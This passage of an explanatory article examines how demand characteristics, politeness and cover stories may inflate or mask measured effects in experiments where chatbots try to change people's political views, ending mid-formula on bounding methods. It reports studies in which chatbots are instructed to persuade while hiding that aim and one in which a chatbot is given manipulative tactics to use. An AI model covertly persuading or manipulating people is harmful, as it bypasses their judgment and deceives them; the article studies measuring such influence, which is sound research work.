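# Demand characteristics and cover stories in experiments on AI persuasion of humans

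## How an experiment on AI persuasion is run

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can infer what a study is about or what response the researchers expect. A cover story is a false or incomplete account of a study's purpose, given so that participants do not guess the real one. Both terms come from experimental psychology, and both apply to newer experiments in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind. These chatbots are large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Researchers report that talking with one for a few minutes can shift people's views on policies and candidates, and can lead them to sign petitions or give money.

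Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies that measure people's attitudes before and after a conversation, the field's most common method according to Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that participants are usually paid to discuss a set political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. How far to believe the results depends a good deal on what participants know while they answer, so this section describes the procedure as participants experience it.

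### The procedure, from the participant's side

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a good template. It reports three large experiments on British adults using 19 language models. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so participants knew before the study began that it was research and that somebody would look at their answers. The fee was fixed, so nobody earned more by changing their mind. A later experiment on petitions, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), paid about £12 an hour.

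Participants next give their consent, after reading that the study may involve a conversation with an AI model. They report their age, education and politics, and rate how much they trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT. The trust question is a second hint about the study's subject. Research teams differ in how much they disclose at this point. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in a set of election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants learned only after the study whether they had been talking to a human or a machine.

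The software then picks an issue at random for the first attitude question, for example whether the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant answers three items on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea (which the researchers score in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. They then explain their view in a text box. By this point they know the topic and have put their ratings and reasons on record.

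Participants don't see the random assignment. Most have a persuasive conversation. A small share, 5% in two of the three experiments, have a placebo conversation on an unrelated topic, which serves as the comparison. In these experiments, the topic was dogs, cats, working from home, or the merits of an iPhone.

In the persuasive conversation, the chatbot has instructions to win the user over to one side of the issue without revealing that this is its goal. But someone who has just given net zero a 40, and then spends nine minutes (the average) reading evidence in favour of it, can tell what the chatbot is trying to do. This is still overt persuasion, a conversation in which the chatbot openly argues for a position on an assigned topic. The person who chatted about dogs may well wonder what dogs have to do with carbon emissions, but nothing in the chat suggests whether to raise or lower their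 rating.

Immediately afterwards, participants answer the same three items again. The repetition makes it easy for both the persuasive and placebo groups to guess that the researchers are looking for a change in their views. Only the persuasive group can also guess the direction, because they received arguments for one side between the two sets of answers.

After participants give their second set of answers, the researchers show them both scores and ask them to explain any difference. Neither this step nor the debriefing can affect the result, because both come after the final measurement. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what the study tested and what they kept hidden. In these experiments, they tell participants that the team wanted to know whether language models could persuade people of a political viewpoint, and that an AI wrote the messages. Debriefing can affect later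 studies, though. The three experiments count 76,977 participants, but these were only 42,357 different people, and anyone who came back after a debriefing already knew what the researchers were measuring.

Other teams follow the same order but change some of the steps. Participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) answer the belief question before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges, and some receive a warning before the conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the placebo conversation with cards that participants turn over to read. They also told participants in the finance and health studies that they were testing a new AI platform, which was untrue, and invented some charities and funds. This is presumably why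 their debriefing includes a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In these experiments, persuading someone means offering reasons and leaving the person to weigh them. Manipulating someone means bypassing or deceiving their judgment, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues make much the same distinction, but they use "persuasion" for both and call the first kind "rational persuasion".

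A ten-point shift in an attitude score looks the same whether a sound argument or a scare story produced it. The DeepMind team's results illustrate this. The team gave one version of the chatbot a list of manipulative tactics to use, and gave another only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. On public policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did, and the team found no significant difference between the two versions. The team calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because it captures the change in the participant but not the method used to produce it.

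The standard design combines elements of persuasion and manipulation. Its chatbot mostly offers facts and arguments, which is persuasion, but it conceals its aim, and Akbulut and colleagues list transparent goals among the features of rational persuasion. The score can also rise without persuasion or manipulation, because a participant may move the slider to be agreeable without changing their mind.

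### Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour

An attitude is an evaluation, such as support for a policy or a preference for a candidate. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a secret group planned some public event. Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, use "belief" for an opinion on a policy, a split of money between two funds and a preference between two food supplements. An intention is what people say they will do. The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) asked participants how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose that day, and also measured their preference between the candidates on a 0–100 scale.

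To measure behaviour, researchers have to give participants something to do. In the petition experiments, participants could go to a separate page and sign a real petition with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished every step. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. A finding about attitudes therefore may not hold for behaviour, and a problem with one kind of measure may not affect the other to the same degree. A signature is harder to fake than a slider position, but participants still sign during a study, a minute after learning what the researchers' chatbot was urging them to do.

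### Scale points and standard deviations

Suppose researchers measure support for a policy on a 100-point scale. Average support rises from 40 to 50 in the group that talks to the persuasive chatbot and from 40 to 41 in the placebo group. The measured effect is the difference between these increases, 10 − 1 = 9 points. Researchers subtract the placebo group's change to avoid attributing to the chatbot the small drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice, even if nobody argues with them.

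Nine points on a 100-point scale can't be compared directly with half a point on a five-point scale, and studies in this field use both. When Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, they found outcomes on five-point scales, 101-point scales and yes/no choices, and had to calculate a common unit themselves. That unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread around their average. Dividing the effect by the SD gives its size relative to the ordinary differences between people:

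effect in SD = effect in scale points ÷ SD of the answers

If the SD in the invented study is 25 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD. With an SD of 15, the same nine-point shift would be 0.6 SD. A large effect in SDs can therefore reflect a big shift or just a group whose members mostly agreed to begin with.

Velez and colleagues also found an effect of 0.36 SD for one overt conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This was 0.49 points on their five-point scale. They then treated one item as a referendum, counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a vote against. Counted this way, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, because many people needed only a small step to move from neutral to support. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report movement along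 their 0–100 scale in "percentage points", but a nine-point move on that scale does not mean that nine people in a hundred switched sides.

### What the nine points are made of

Researchers never see a view, only an answer. Each group's movement is therefore the sum of two things: real change in what people think, and reporting shift, which is a change in the answer a participant gives without a matching change in the view held. Subtracting one group from the other leaves:

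measured effect = real change + the difference in reporting shift between the groups

"Real change" here means the change that the persuasive conversation causes over and above the placebo. One way to fill in the invented example is this:

| | Before | After | Movement | Real change | Reporting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 50 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Placebo conversation | 40 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
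| Difference | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Three of the nine points are reporting shift, so the real change is 6 points, or 0.24 SD rather than 0.36. But the researchers have only the first three columns, which give the sum of the real change and the difference in reporting shift, not each one separately. The same data would fit a real change of 9 and no difference in reporting shift. They would also fit a real change of 11 and a difference of −2, which could happen if people who resent a pushy chatbot, or want to look consistent, report less change than took place.

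Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything they bring to the study, including their politics, their trust in AI, and their eagerness to please researchers. It can't equalise what happens to them afterwards. Both groups may contain the same number of people who want to please the researchers, but only the treatment group has spent nine minutes learning which answer would do so. Because the cue is part of the treatment, its effect is included in the difference between the groups and mistaken for persuasion.

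A bigger sample doesn't help either. It shrinks the random error, so the researchers become very sure of the 9 but learn nothing about the 6. Adjusting for people's first answers has the same limit. The placebo conversation removes any shift that both groups share, such as the single point in the lower row of the table, which comes from sitting in a study and answering the same question twice. It doesn't remove the shift that depends on having heard one side argued.

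Whether a measured 9 points is really 6 matters because people outside the laboratory use these figures, some of them to judge the risk to elections. A referee of the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, doubted that two or three points on a 100-point scale amounted to a meaningful influence on the outcome, even taking every point as real. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because people seldom have such conversations unprompted, and any reporting shift would add to that overstatement. Developers and governments also use the figures to judge whether AI models are safe. Hackenburg and Tappin's team includes staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Google used the method of Akbulut and colleagues for the manipulation results it published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. If reporting shift added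 the same three points to every model's score, the ranking of models would stay the same, but it might not. A model that makes it more obvious which answer the researchers want could score higher without changing more people's minds.

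## What demand characteristics are, and how a persuading chatbot supplies them

The worry that people in a study will work out what the researchers want, and supply it, is much older than chatbots. Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, ran into the problem while looking, without success, for a task so pointless that only a hypnotised person would keep doing it. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving people some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches and told them to carry on until he came back. After five and a half hours they were still working, and he gave up. In another version, people picked up a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept that up for hours too, and explained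 afterwards that it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

These were pilot studies with three or four people to a group, and Orne called them highly informal, but they illustrate how much goodwill participants can bring. Orne thought participants share the researcher's belief that the study will do some good for science, and so have a stake in its success. He often heard participants ask at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?"

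Someone with that attitude tries to work out a study's real purpose and then respond in a way that supports its hypothesis. Orne called "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject" demand characteristics. He included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter and the laboratory, but he thought researchers often overlooked the procedure itself. If they give the same test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". The standard AI persuasion experiment uses this design, with participants rating net zero, for example, before and after they chat with an AI.

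To see whether cues alone could produce a false finding, Orne and a colleague turned to sensory deprivation research, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. They suspected that the health screening, the alarming release forms and the red panic button accounted for some of the reported effects, so they kept these features and left out the deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had the panic button. A control group of ten had no button and knew from the start that they were controls. Of the 14 quantifiable measures, 13 differed in the predicted direction, and six of those differences passed a lenient 10% significance threshold. A combined test gave p = 0.001. The study was small, but both groups had the same room and food, so the difference had to come from what they thought was going on.

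Orne thought participants were unaware of most of this role-playing. He also suspected that cues work best when they convey the study's purpose without being obvious, because a participant who clearly sees what the experimenter wants may "lean over backwards to be honest". If he was right, chatbot studies are not necessarily full of demand effects, since a chatbot that argues for one side is seldom subtle.

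### Three conditions and four roles

Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) write in *People Studying People* that a cue produces a demand effect only if the participant notices it, wants to act on it, and is able to. A participant who skims the chat and doesn't notice which side it took can't be influenced by the cue, and one who doesn't care how the study turns out has no reason to respond to it. Someone who rated their support at 100 before the chat can't give a higher rating afterward. Rosnow and Rosenthal expect this last obstacle to prevent demand effects in few studies, because researchers rarely design one in which participants are unable to respond.

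A participant must meet all three conditions, so the proportions multiply. In the invented study from the previous section, the persuasive conversation produced three points more reporting shift than the placebo. Suppose that 60% of participants notice which answer the researchers seem to want, half of those want to give it, and all of them have room on the scale. That makes 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 30% of the group. If each of them adds ten points, the average rises by three. A third of the nine-point result is then spurious, even though most people answer honestly.

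Psychologists have argued most about the motive, and have proposed four roles that a participant might play. The helpful participant, Orne's "good subject", wants to confirm the hypothesis. The contrary participant works out the hypothesis and tries to spoil it. The anxious participant, described by Milton Rosenberg, cares mainly about the researchers' opinion of them. The faithful participant follows the instructions. This last idea grew out of a dispute between Orne and Stanley Milgram over Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. Orne disagreed with Milgram's view that these people were obeying, and thought they were playing along.

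If these four people talked to a chatbot that argues for net zero, the helpful one would raise their rating, the contrary one would lower it, and the faithful one would report whatever they thought afterwards. The anxious one is hard to predict, because changing your mind after nine minutes with a chatbot could look open-minded or gullible.

Attempts to find out which role is typical were inconclusive. Rosnow and Leona Aiken asked 88 students to judge how alike various situations were. The students judged being in a psychology experiment to be most like giving anonymously to charity and working unpaid as a laboratory assistant. This favours the helpful role, but it shows how students picture the role rather than how they behave in it. Harold Sigall and colleagues designed an experiment in which helping the researcher would make participants look bad, and found that participants chose to look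 good. Another team modified the experiment and found the reverse, but a third team again found that participants chose to look good. Christensen reviewed this literature in *Positive Self-Presentation* and concluded that none of the four roles had conclusive support. He proposed instead that participants chiefly want to present themselves well. If so, a chatbot study could overstate or understate persuasion, depending on whether participants think that changing their mind makes them look good.

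### Effects that resemble demand effects

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is watching, whatever the watcher hopes to see. A participant who expects researchers to read the transcript may follow the chatbot's arguments more closely than they would at home. Subtracting the placebo group's change doesn't fully remove this effect, because closer attention can make an argument about carbon emissions more persuasive, but closer attention to a placebo chat about dogs doesn't change anyone's view of emissions. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, separates observation from demand in a small experiment on writing with a chatbot. All 21 writers knew they were in a study, but only some read a warning that software would scan their text for AI use, so the comparison measures the effect of the added scrutiny rather than of ordinary awareness of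 being in a study. Tabach also cites a systematic review of 19 studies that found no single observer effect, so the term "Hawthorne effect" may cover several different effects.

Social desirability is the pull towards answers that other people approve of. After a chat about refugees, for example, a participant may report a warmer view than they hold because a cold one sounds bad. Social desirability pushes answers the same way whichever side the chatbot took, while the direction of an ordinary demand effect depends on the chatbot's side. Researchers may therefore be able to tell the two apart by having the chatbot argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others.

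In experimenter expectancy, the researcher's own expectations affect the results. An assistant who expects the chatbot to persuade people might read a grudging "fair point" in a transcript as a change of mind. The clearest demonstration involves rats, which can't guess a hypothesis. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment in which 23 people each ran one rat through a maze. Some of the rats had lost brain tissue to surgery, and some of the labels saying that a rat had done so were false. The label made a slightly larger difference to the rats' performance (1.02 SD) than the surgery did (0.79 SD). Automated chats and on-screen questions remove most opportunities for this influence, though researchers still write the chatbot's instructions and choose how to analyse the answers.

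A placebo effect comes from expecting a treatment to work. If researchers tell people that they are about to talk to the most persuasive AI ever built, they may find the same paragraph more convincing. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a similar effect in a typing study. Participants believed they were evaluating a "research-based" keyboard, and this belief improved both their performance and their opinion of the experience. The experiments were computerised, but that did not prevent the effect.

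The term "placebo conversation" can mislead. A sugar pill is a good control because patients who take it expect much the same as patients who take the drug. But hardly anyone expects a chat about dogs to change their view of net zero, so the control and treatment groups differ in what they expect as well as in what they read. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* (Corneille and Lush, 2023) describes this kind of difference as a major threat to the interpretation of an experiment.

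### When a cue changes the experience itself

Olivier Corneille and Peter Lush, two psychologists, argue that moving a slider while keeping one's opinion is only one form a demand effect can take. They sort participants by what they believe (some guess the hypothesis, some guess wrong, and perhaps some form no guess) and by whether they want to comply or resist. They also distinguish three ways a participant can respond. One is to fake the response. Another is to imagine the experience deliberately, as a reader absorbed in a novel feels real fear for a fictional character. The third and least familiar is phenomenological control, in which people produce an experience to fit an expectation without noticing that they are producing it.

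Their most striking example is a 1966 study in which researchers gave people distilled water and made them say whether it contained salt. In follow-up interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Their willingness to repeat the claim under oath suggests that they weren't faking. Lush, in *Demand characteristics and indirect suggestion effects in psychological experiments*, extends the point to medicine, treating placebo effects as genuine changes in experience brought about by such cues.

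Corneille and Lush also discuss a case that involves attitudes. In the 1950s, psychologists paired nonsense syllables with pleasant or unpleasant words, and people came to rate the syllables accordingly. In later studies, the ratings shifted even when researchers only told people about such pairings. Monte Page found the original effect only in participants who had both noticed the pairings and understood the purpose of the study, and he concluded that the "conditioned attitudes" were nothing but demand. Arthur Staats, one of the psychologists behind the original work, replied that Page's 17-item questionnaire could have led participants to say they had seen through the study. Neither side could show when participants had worked out the study's purpose.

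If cues can change what people think or feel, then demand effects and reporting shift are not the same thing. The real change in the previous section's equation has two parts:

measured effect = change from the arguments + change from the cues + difference in reporting shift

Suppose that, of the six points of real change in the invented study, five come from the chatbot's evidence. The other point comes from participants who sensed that they were expected to be moved, and felt moved as a result. They are sincere, so they would report the same change if promised anonymity, and probably if given a lie detector test. But the change depends on cues from the study, and someone chatting at home might not show it. The demand effect is that one point plus whatever part of the reporting shift the cues caused.

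It is unclear how much this matters for persuasion. People have reasons for their opinion of carbon taxes, but not for tasting salt, and Corneille and Lush offer no example involving political argument. Researchers could investigate by measuring participants' capacity for phenomenological control, which differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. According to *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters*, this capacity predicts some changes in reported experience when researchers leave demand uncontrolled. If people with more of it also changed their opinions more after a persuasive chat, that would be a reason to suspect that demand cues contributed to the change.

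### Why AI persuasion studies might be unusually vulnerable

The argument has four premises:

1. The chatbot makes clear which answer it is arguing for.
2. Participants take the chatbot's aim to be the researchers' aim.
3. Participants want to help the researchers.
4. A rating scale lets them do so at no cost.

If all four hold, some participants will report more agreement than the arguments produced. Most of this would also apply to an experiment with a printed essay, where the essay takes a side and the experiment ends with a rating scale. The chatbot differs mainly in its connection to the researchers. A newspaper column comes from its author and the newspaper, whereas the researchers chose the chatbot, put it on the participant's screen and asked the participant to talk to it. The chatbot also replies, so a participant who misses the point the first time will get it again.

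The safest premise is that the chatbot makes its side clear, since participants see several minutes of one-sided evidence. Exceptions include a chatbot that mostly asks questions, or hidden persuasion spread in small amounts across other tasks. But making its side clear doesn't guarantee a bigger demand effect. If Orne's hunch about obvious cues is correct, the participants who see the chatbot's aim most clearly may take the most care to report their own view.

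It is much less certain that participants attribute the chatbot's aim to the researchers. Orne (1973), in *Communication by the total experimental situation*, pointed out that how people interpret a message depends on its context and their own perceptions, and the context here allows several readings. A participant might think the researchers support net zero, or that they don't care about net zero but hope to show that AI is persuasive. Either belief would give the participant a reason to raise their rating. Another might suppose that the researchers are worried about AI manipulation and hope to find that people can withstand it, in which case the helpful response is to leave the rating unchanged. Others will assume the researchers have no preference, which is often true, since the same team may have the chatbot argue the opposite side with the next person.

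The available evidence on this is indirect. People do wonder why a chatbot behaves as it does. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 26 participants expressed scepticism about a chatbot that adapted its position to theirs and complimented them. Velez and colleagues had participants rate how biased their chatbot seemed, and compared the ratings after persuasive and placebo chats. This can show whether people notice a slant, but they may think a chatbot is biased without attributing the bias to the researchers. Asking participants directly what result they thought the researchers hoped for would be more useful.

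Participants may disagree about what the researchers want. If half shift their answers up to help and half shift them down for the same reason, the average demand effect is zero, even though nobody answers quite honestly. The shifts also spread the answers out, which raises the SD and makes the persuasive effect look smaller in SD units. But a study can push participants toward one guess. When researchers warn some participants that an AI may try to mislead them, as in the AI literacy experiment, the warning suggests that resistance is the right answer. Some of the warning's apparent protection could then be a demand effect that works against the chatbot.

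The most relevant older evidence on participants' wish to help comes from a persuasion experiment by Irwin Silverman, in which students read a 250-word argument for using closed-circuit television to lecture to large classes. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that the argument persuaded students more easily when he told them they were "subjects in an experiment", and when they had to sign their opinions rather than give them anonymously. Participants in AI persuasion studies know they are in a study but generally don't sign their ratings, so the first finding suggests they would be easier to persuade and the second suggests they would be harder to persuade. It's also hard to say how far people who do studies online for pay share the goodwill of students in the 1960s. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling Prolific participants the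 hypothesis changed their beliefs about it but not their answers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* finds a small average shift towards the hypothesis, but the effect in other settings could plausibly range from a large shift towards it to a shift away from it.

Some participants will want to undermine the hypothesis. A chatbot that has been pushing for nine minutes may well provoke reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom under pressure. In the example of the three-point shift, if another 10% of the group are annoyed enough to rate the policy ten points lower than they really would, the measured shift falls to two points. Corneille and Lush note that a contrary participant who has misread the hypothesis can end up supporting it. Someone who believes that the researchers want to see resistance, and wants to disappoint them, will report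 being persuaded.

Complying by dragging a slider from 40 to 55 takes no money and hardly any effort, but it can be uncomfortable. The participant has put an earlier answer and reasons on record, so a large move may feel like admitting a mistake or letting down their own political side. A small move avoids most of that discomfort, which is a problem because the effects in this field are often small. Requiring more effort doesn't guarantee honesty either. Orne's participants did hours of arithmetic to be helpful, and the people with the "research-based" keyboard actually typed better.

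The argument therefore establishes a risk of bias, most likely upward, but not the size of that bias. Its weakest step is the inference from the chatbot's aim to the researchers' aim. The claim that chatbot studies are worse than other persuasion experiments depends most on that step.

### Politeness to a computer

A participant might also go along with a chatbot to please it. Clifford Nass and his collaborators first published on people's courtesy toward computers in 1994. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported two studies of 30 people each. In the first, participants did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, and their ratings varied less. The second study found the same with computers that spoke. People give kinder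 answers when a human interviewer asks about himself or herself, and the researchers concluded that they do the same with computers. The finding became a standard example of the theory that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they deny doing so.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and did not reproduce the finding. As in the original, a computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. In the original, the average rating was 5.6 when participants answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one, with ten people in each group. Heyselaar found 5.7 on both. Her explanation is that a computer that behaved at all socially was surprising in the early 1990s and ordinary by 2022. She also mentions that participants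 may have assumed the two computers shared data, and so were polite on both. Both of her groups scored about the same as the original's polite group, which fits this second explanation rather well, although the samples come from different countries and are three decades apart. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, looked for a similar effect with robots, and their data did not support it.

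Neither of these replications used a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the old theory will apply to chatbots because they are still new and give off richer social cues than a desktop computer, but it does not replicate the politeness experiment. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also notes that the original work mostly involved single interactions with computers that followed fixed rules. Everyday manners offer little support for the idea that people defer to chatbots. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5% blunt, 5.6% polite and 0.4% deferential. Still, people who are blunt when asking for help with a spreadsheet might behave differently when a chatbot disagrees with them about immigration.

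If some people agree with a chatbot out of politeness, this is a demand effect when they do so because they think the study calls for agreement. If they would be just as polite to the same chatbot at home, the study's cues aren't responsible. The chatbot has then exerted real social influence on what they say, though it may not have changed what they think. This politeness would produce reporting shift without any demand.

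The usual procedure gives some protection against politeness toward the chatbot. Participants report their final view on a survey page after the chat has ended, and the question is about net zero, not the chatbot's performance. This is closer to rating Nass's computer on a different machine than on the same one, so politeness should affect the conversation more than the score. The protection fails if participants regard the chatbot and the survey as one system, as Heyselaar's participants may have done with their two computers. It also doesn't help when the outcome is an action. If someone signs a petition because refusing the chatbot felt rude, a campaign using that chatbot still gets the signature.

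## How large demand effects are when they are measured

Researchers can measure a demand effect by creating demand on purpose. They tell a random part of the sample what result they expect, tell the rest nothing, and compare the answers. How far the informed participants' answers shift towards the hypothesis shows how large a demand effect that particular cue can cause.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

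Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried this on five well-known political science experiments, using five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one experiment, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and half saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Another tested whether people prefer news stories from outlets that favour their own party. The other three concerned an attack on a democratic or non-democratic country developing nuclear weapons, welfare for an unlucky or lazy man, and job applicants with names that sound white or African American.

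Before an experiment began, some participants read a hint about its purpose and others read the full hypothesis. In one survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible reason. One group learned that the researchers expected people to choose news outlets friendly to their party, and another that they expected people to choose critical outlets in order to be open-minded. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated:

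demand effect = (treated − control, among informed participants) − (treated − control, among uninformed participants)

If the free-speech article raised support for the rally by 10 points among people who did not know the hypothesis and by 12 among people who did, the demand effect would be 2 points. In the actual data, neither the hints nor the full statements made the treatment effects reliably larger. The clearest difference was in the first news experiment, where people who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, but this did not happen again in the second.

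To test whether participants were willing to help but couldn't work out how, Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by 5 points, a borderline significant increase, in the welfare experiment. It had no detectable effect on participants from the survey company Qualtrics, or on average across all the experiments that offered it. So some people can produce a demand effect when they are paid to, but few seem to do so without payment.

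These results depend on participants having absorbed the cue, and many had not. When participants later had to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, 33% of those who had received no information chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Reading the full hypothesis raised this by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey. Mummolo and Peterson reasonably see this inattention as protection against demand effects, but it also makes a null result less informative. If stating the hypothesis informed an extra 20% of a group, and each of those people raised their answer by ten points on a 100-point scale to please the researchers, the group's average would rise by only two points. The first survey split 1,395 people across six groups, so if answers had a standard deviation of 25, its estimate of the demand effect would have a margin of error of about six points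 either way, too wide to detect a two-point shift.

Some participants may also have guessed the hypothesis without help, in which case even the uninformed group's results would contain a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson therefore identified people who had guessed the hypothesis of their first experiment and looked at how they behaved in the next one. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among these people than among the rest, with a standard error of 4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the 6-point estimate is accurate, these people, who made up 38% of the sample, would inflate an average treatment effect from about 18 points to about 21.

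To see how much that would matter, the two researchers subtracted three points from each of 40 treatment effects in an earlier collection of survey experiments. Only two lost statistical significance. Four changed sign, but none of those had been significant before. They concluded that demand is unlikely to spoil a survey experiment unless it is designed to detect a very small effect. Some AI persuasion experiments study effects that small. A three-point error makes little difference to a 20-point shift, but it could account for all of a two- or three-point shift in support for a candidate.

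More recently, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, where many AI persuasion researchers recruit participants. One was a dictator game, in which participants decide how much of a sum of money to give away. Another presented a moral dilemma, and the third tried to change attitudes towards a social group. The cue about the hypothesis changed what participants believed it was, but *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no detectable change in any of the three outcomes. The attitude experiment is the closest of the three to a persuasion study, and it is probably the best single reason to doubt that Prolific participants will say they have changed their minds just because a researcher expects it.

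### Asking for a particular answer

A hypothesis about the difference between two groups is hard for participants to act on. Someone who reads that people are more hostile to undemocratic countries and then sees only a democracy has to work out that the helpful response is to be a little less hostile than usual. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested a more direct cue in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In a study with about 19,000 online participants, they created demand in 11 standard economic tasks, including the dictator game, risky investments, a lying game, and ten minutes of alternately pressing two keys.

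De Quidt and colleagues used two strengths of cue. In the weak version, participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more, or less, than they normally would. The strong version began "You will do us a favor if you" and then asked for more or less. For each task, the researchers measured the gap between the group with the upward cue and the group with the downward cue. With weak cues, the gap averaged 0.13 SD and ranged from almost nothing for unpaid key-pressing to 0.29 SD for people deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them. With strong cues, it averaged 0.6 SD and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 SD.

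On the 100-point scale from the invented study, with its SD of 25, those averages are about 3 points when researchers say what they expect and 15 points when they ask for a particular answer as a favour. Each figure is the difference between participants cued to answer higher and participants cued to answer lower, so a single cue would normally move answers by less. The 15-point difference is still larger than the nine-point persuasion effect in that example.

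In a further experiment, participants played the dictator game or the investment game once without a cue and once with a strong one. About 65% changed their choices in the requested direction, 30% didn't change them, and 5% did the opposite. These participants seem much more like Orne's eager volunteers than the indifferent survey-takers in the political science experiments. Real money made little difference, since people making hypothetical choices responded about as much as people playing for stakes of around a dollar. In the key-pressing task, however, the strong cue had about 3.5 times as much effect on unpaid participants as on those earning money for each point.

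A demand effect can be large enough to measure and still too small to change a study's conclusion. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could rig a result by applying the strong cue in opposite directions to the two sides of a comparison. They used 236 students and larger samples from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. One comparison involved people's tendency to overpay for long shots. Even when asked, as a favour, to name lower prices, the students offered on average $0.74 more than a lottery ticket was worth. The cues did not eliminate or reverse a real effect in any of the samples. But where the true difference was zero, they could create a false one in the larger online samples, because large samples can detect small effects.

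### Why the average is a poor guide

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). That is more than half of the 0.36 SD effect that Velez and colleagues found for one overt conversation about basic income. However, nobody knows whether demand influenced that result by an average amount.

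The confidence interval describes only the average effect. Individual effects vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and a further 0.18 between results within the same study. The meta-analysis therefore also gives a prediction interval of −0.46 to 0.89, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. At the bottom of that range, participants who know the hypothesis would shift their responses clearly away from it.

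If the effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, roughly a quarter are negative and about a third are larger than 0.36 SD. The demand effect in an AI persuasion study could therefore be large enough to account for the entire finding, or it could be negative and hide some genuine persuasion. The null results on Prolific are consistent with the same distribution. The meta-analysis doesn't provide a standard correction that researchers could subtract from every study.

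### Putting bounds on an effect

Instead of borrowing a figure from other studies, researchers can measure sensitivity to demand in their own. de Quidt and colleagues provide a procedure for this. Some people in the treated group receive a cue asking for higher answers (a positive cue) and some receive one asking for lower answers (a negative cue), and the researchers do the same in the control group. The true effect should then lie between two limits:

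lower bound = treated mean under a negative cue − control mean under a positive cue

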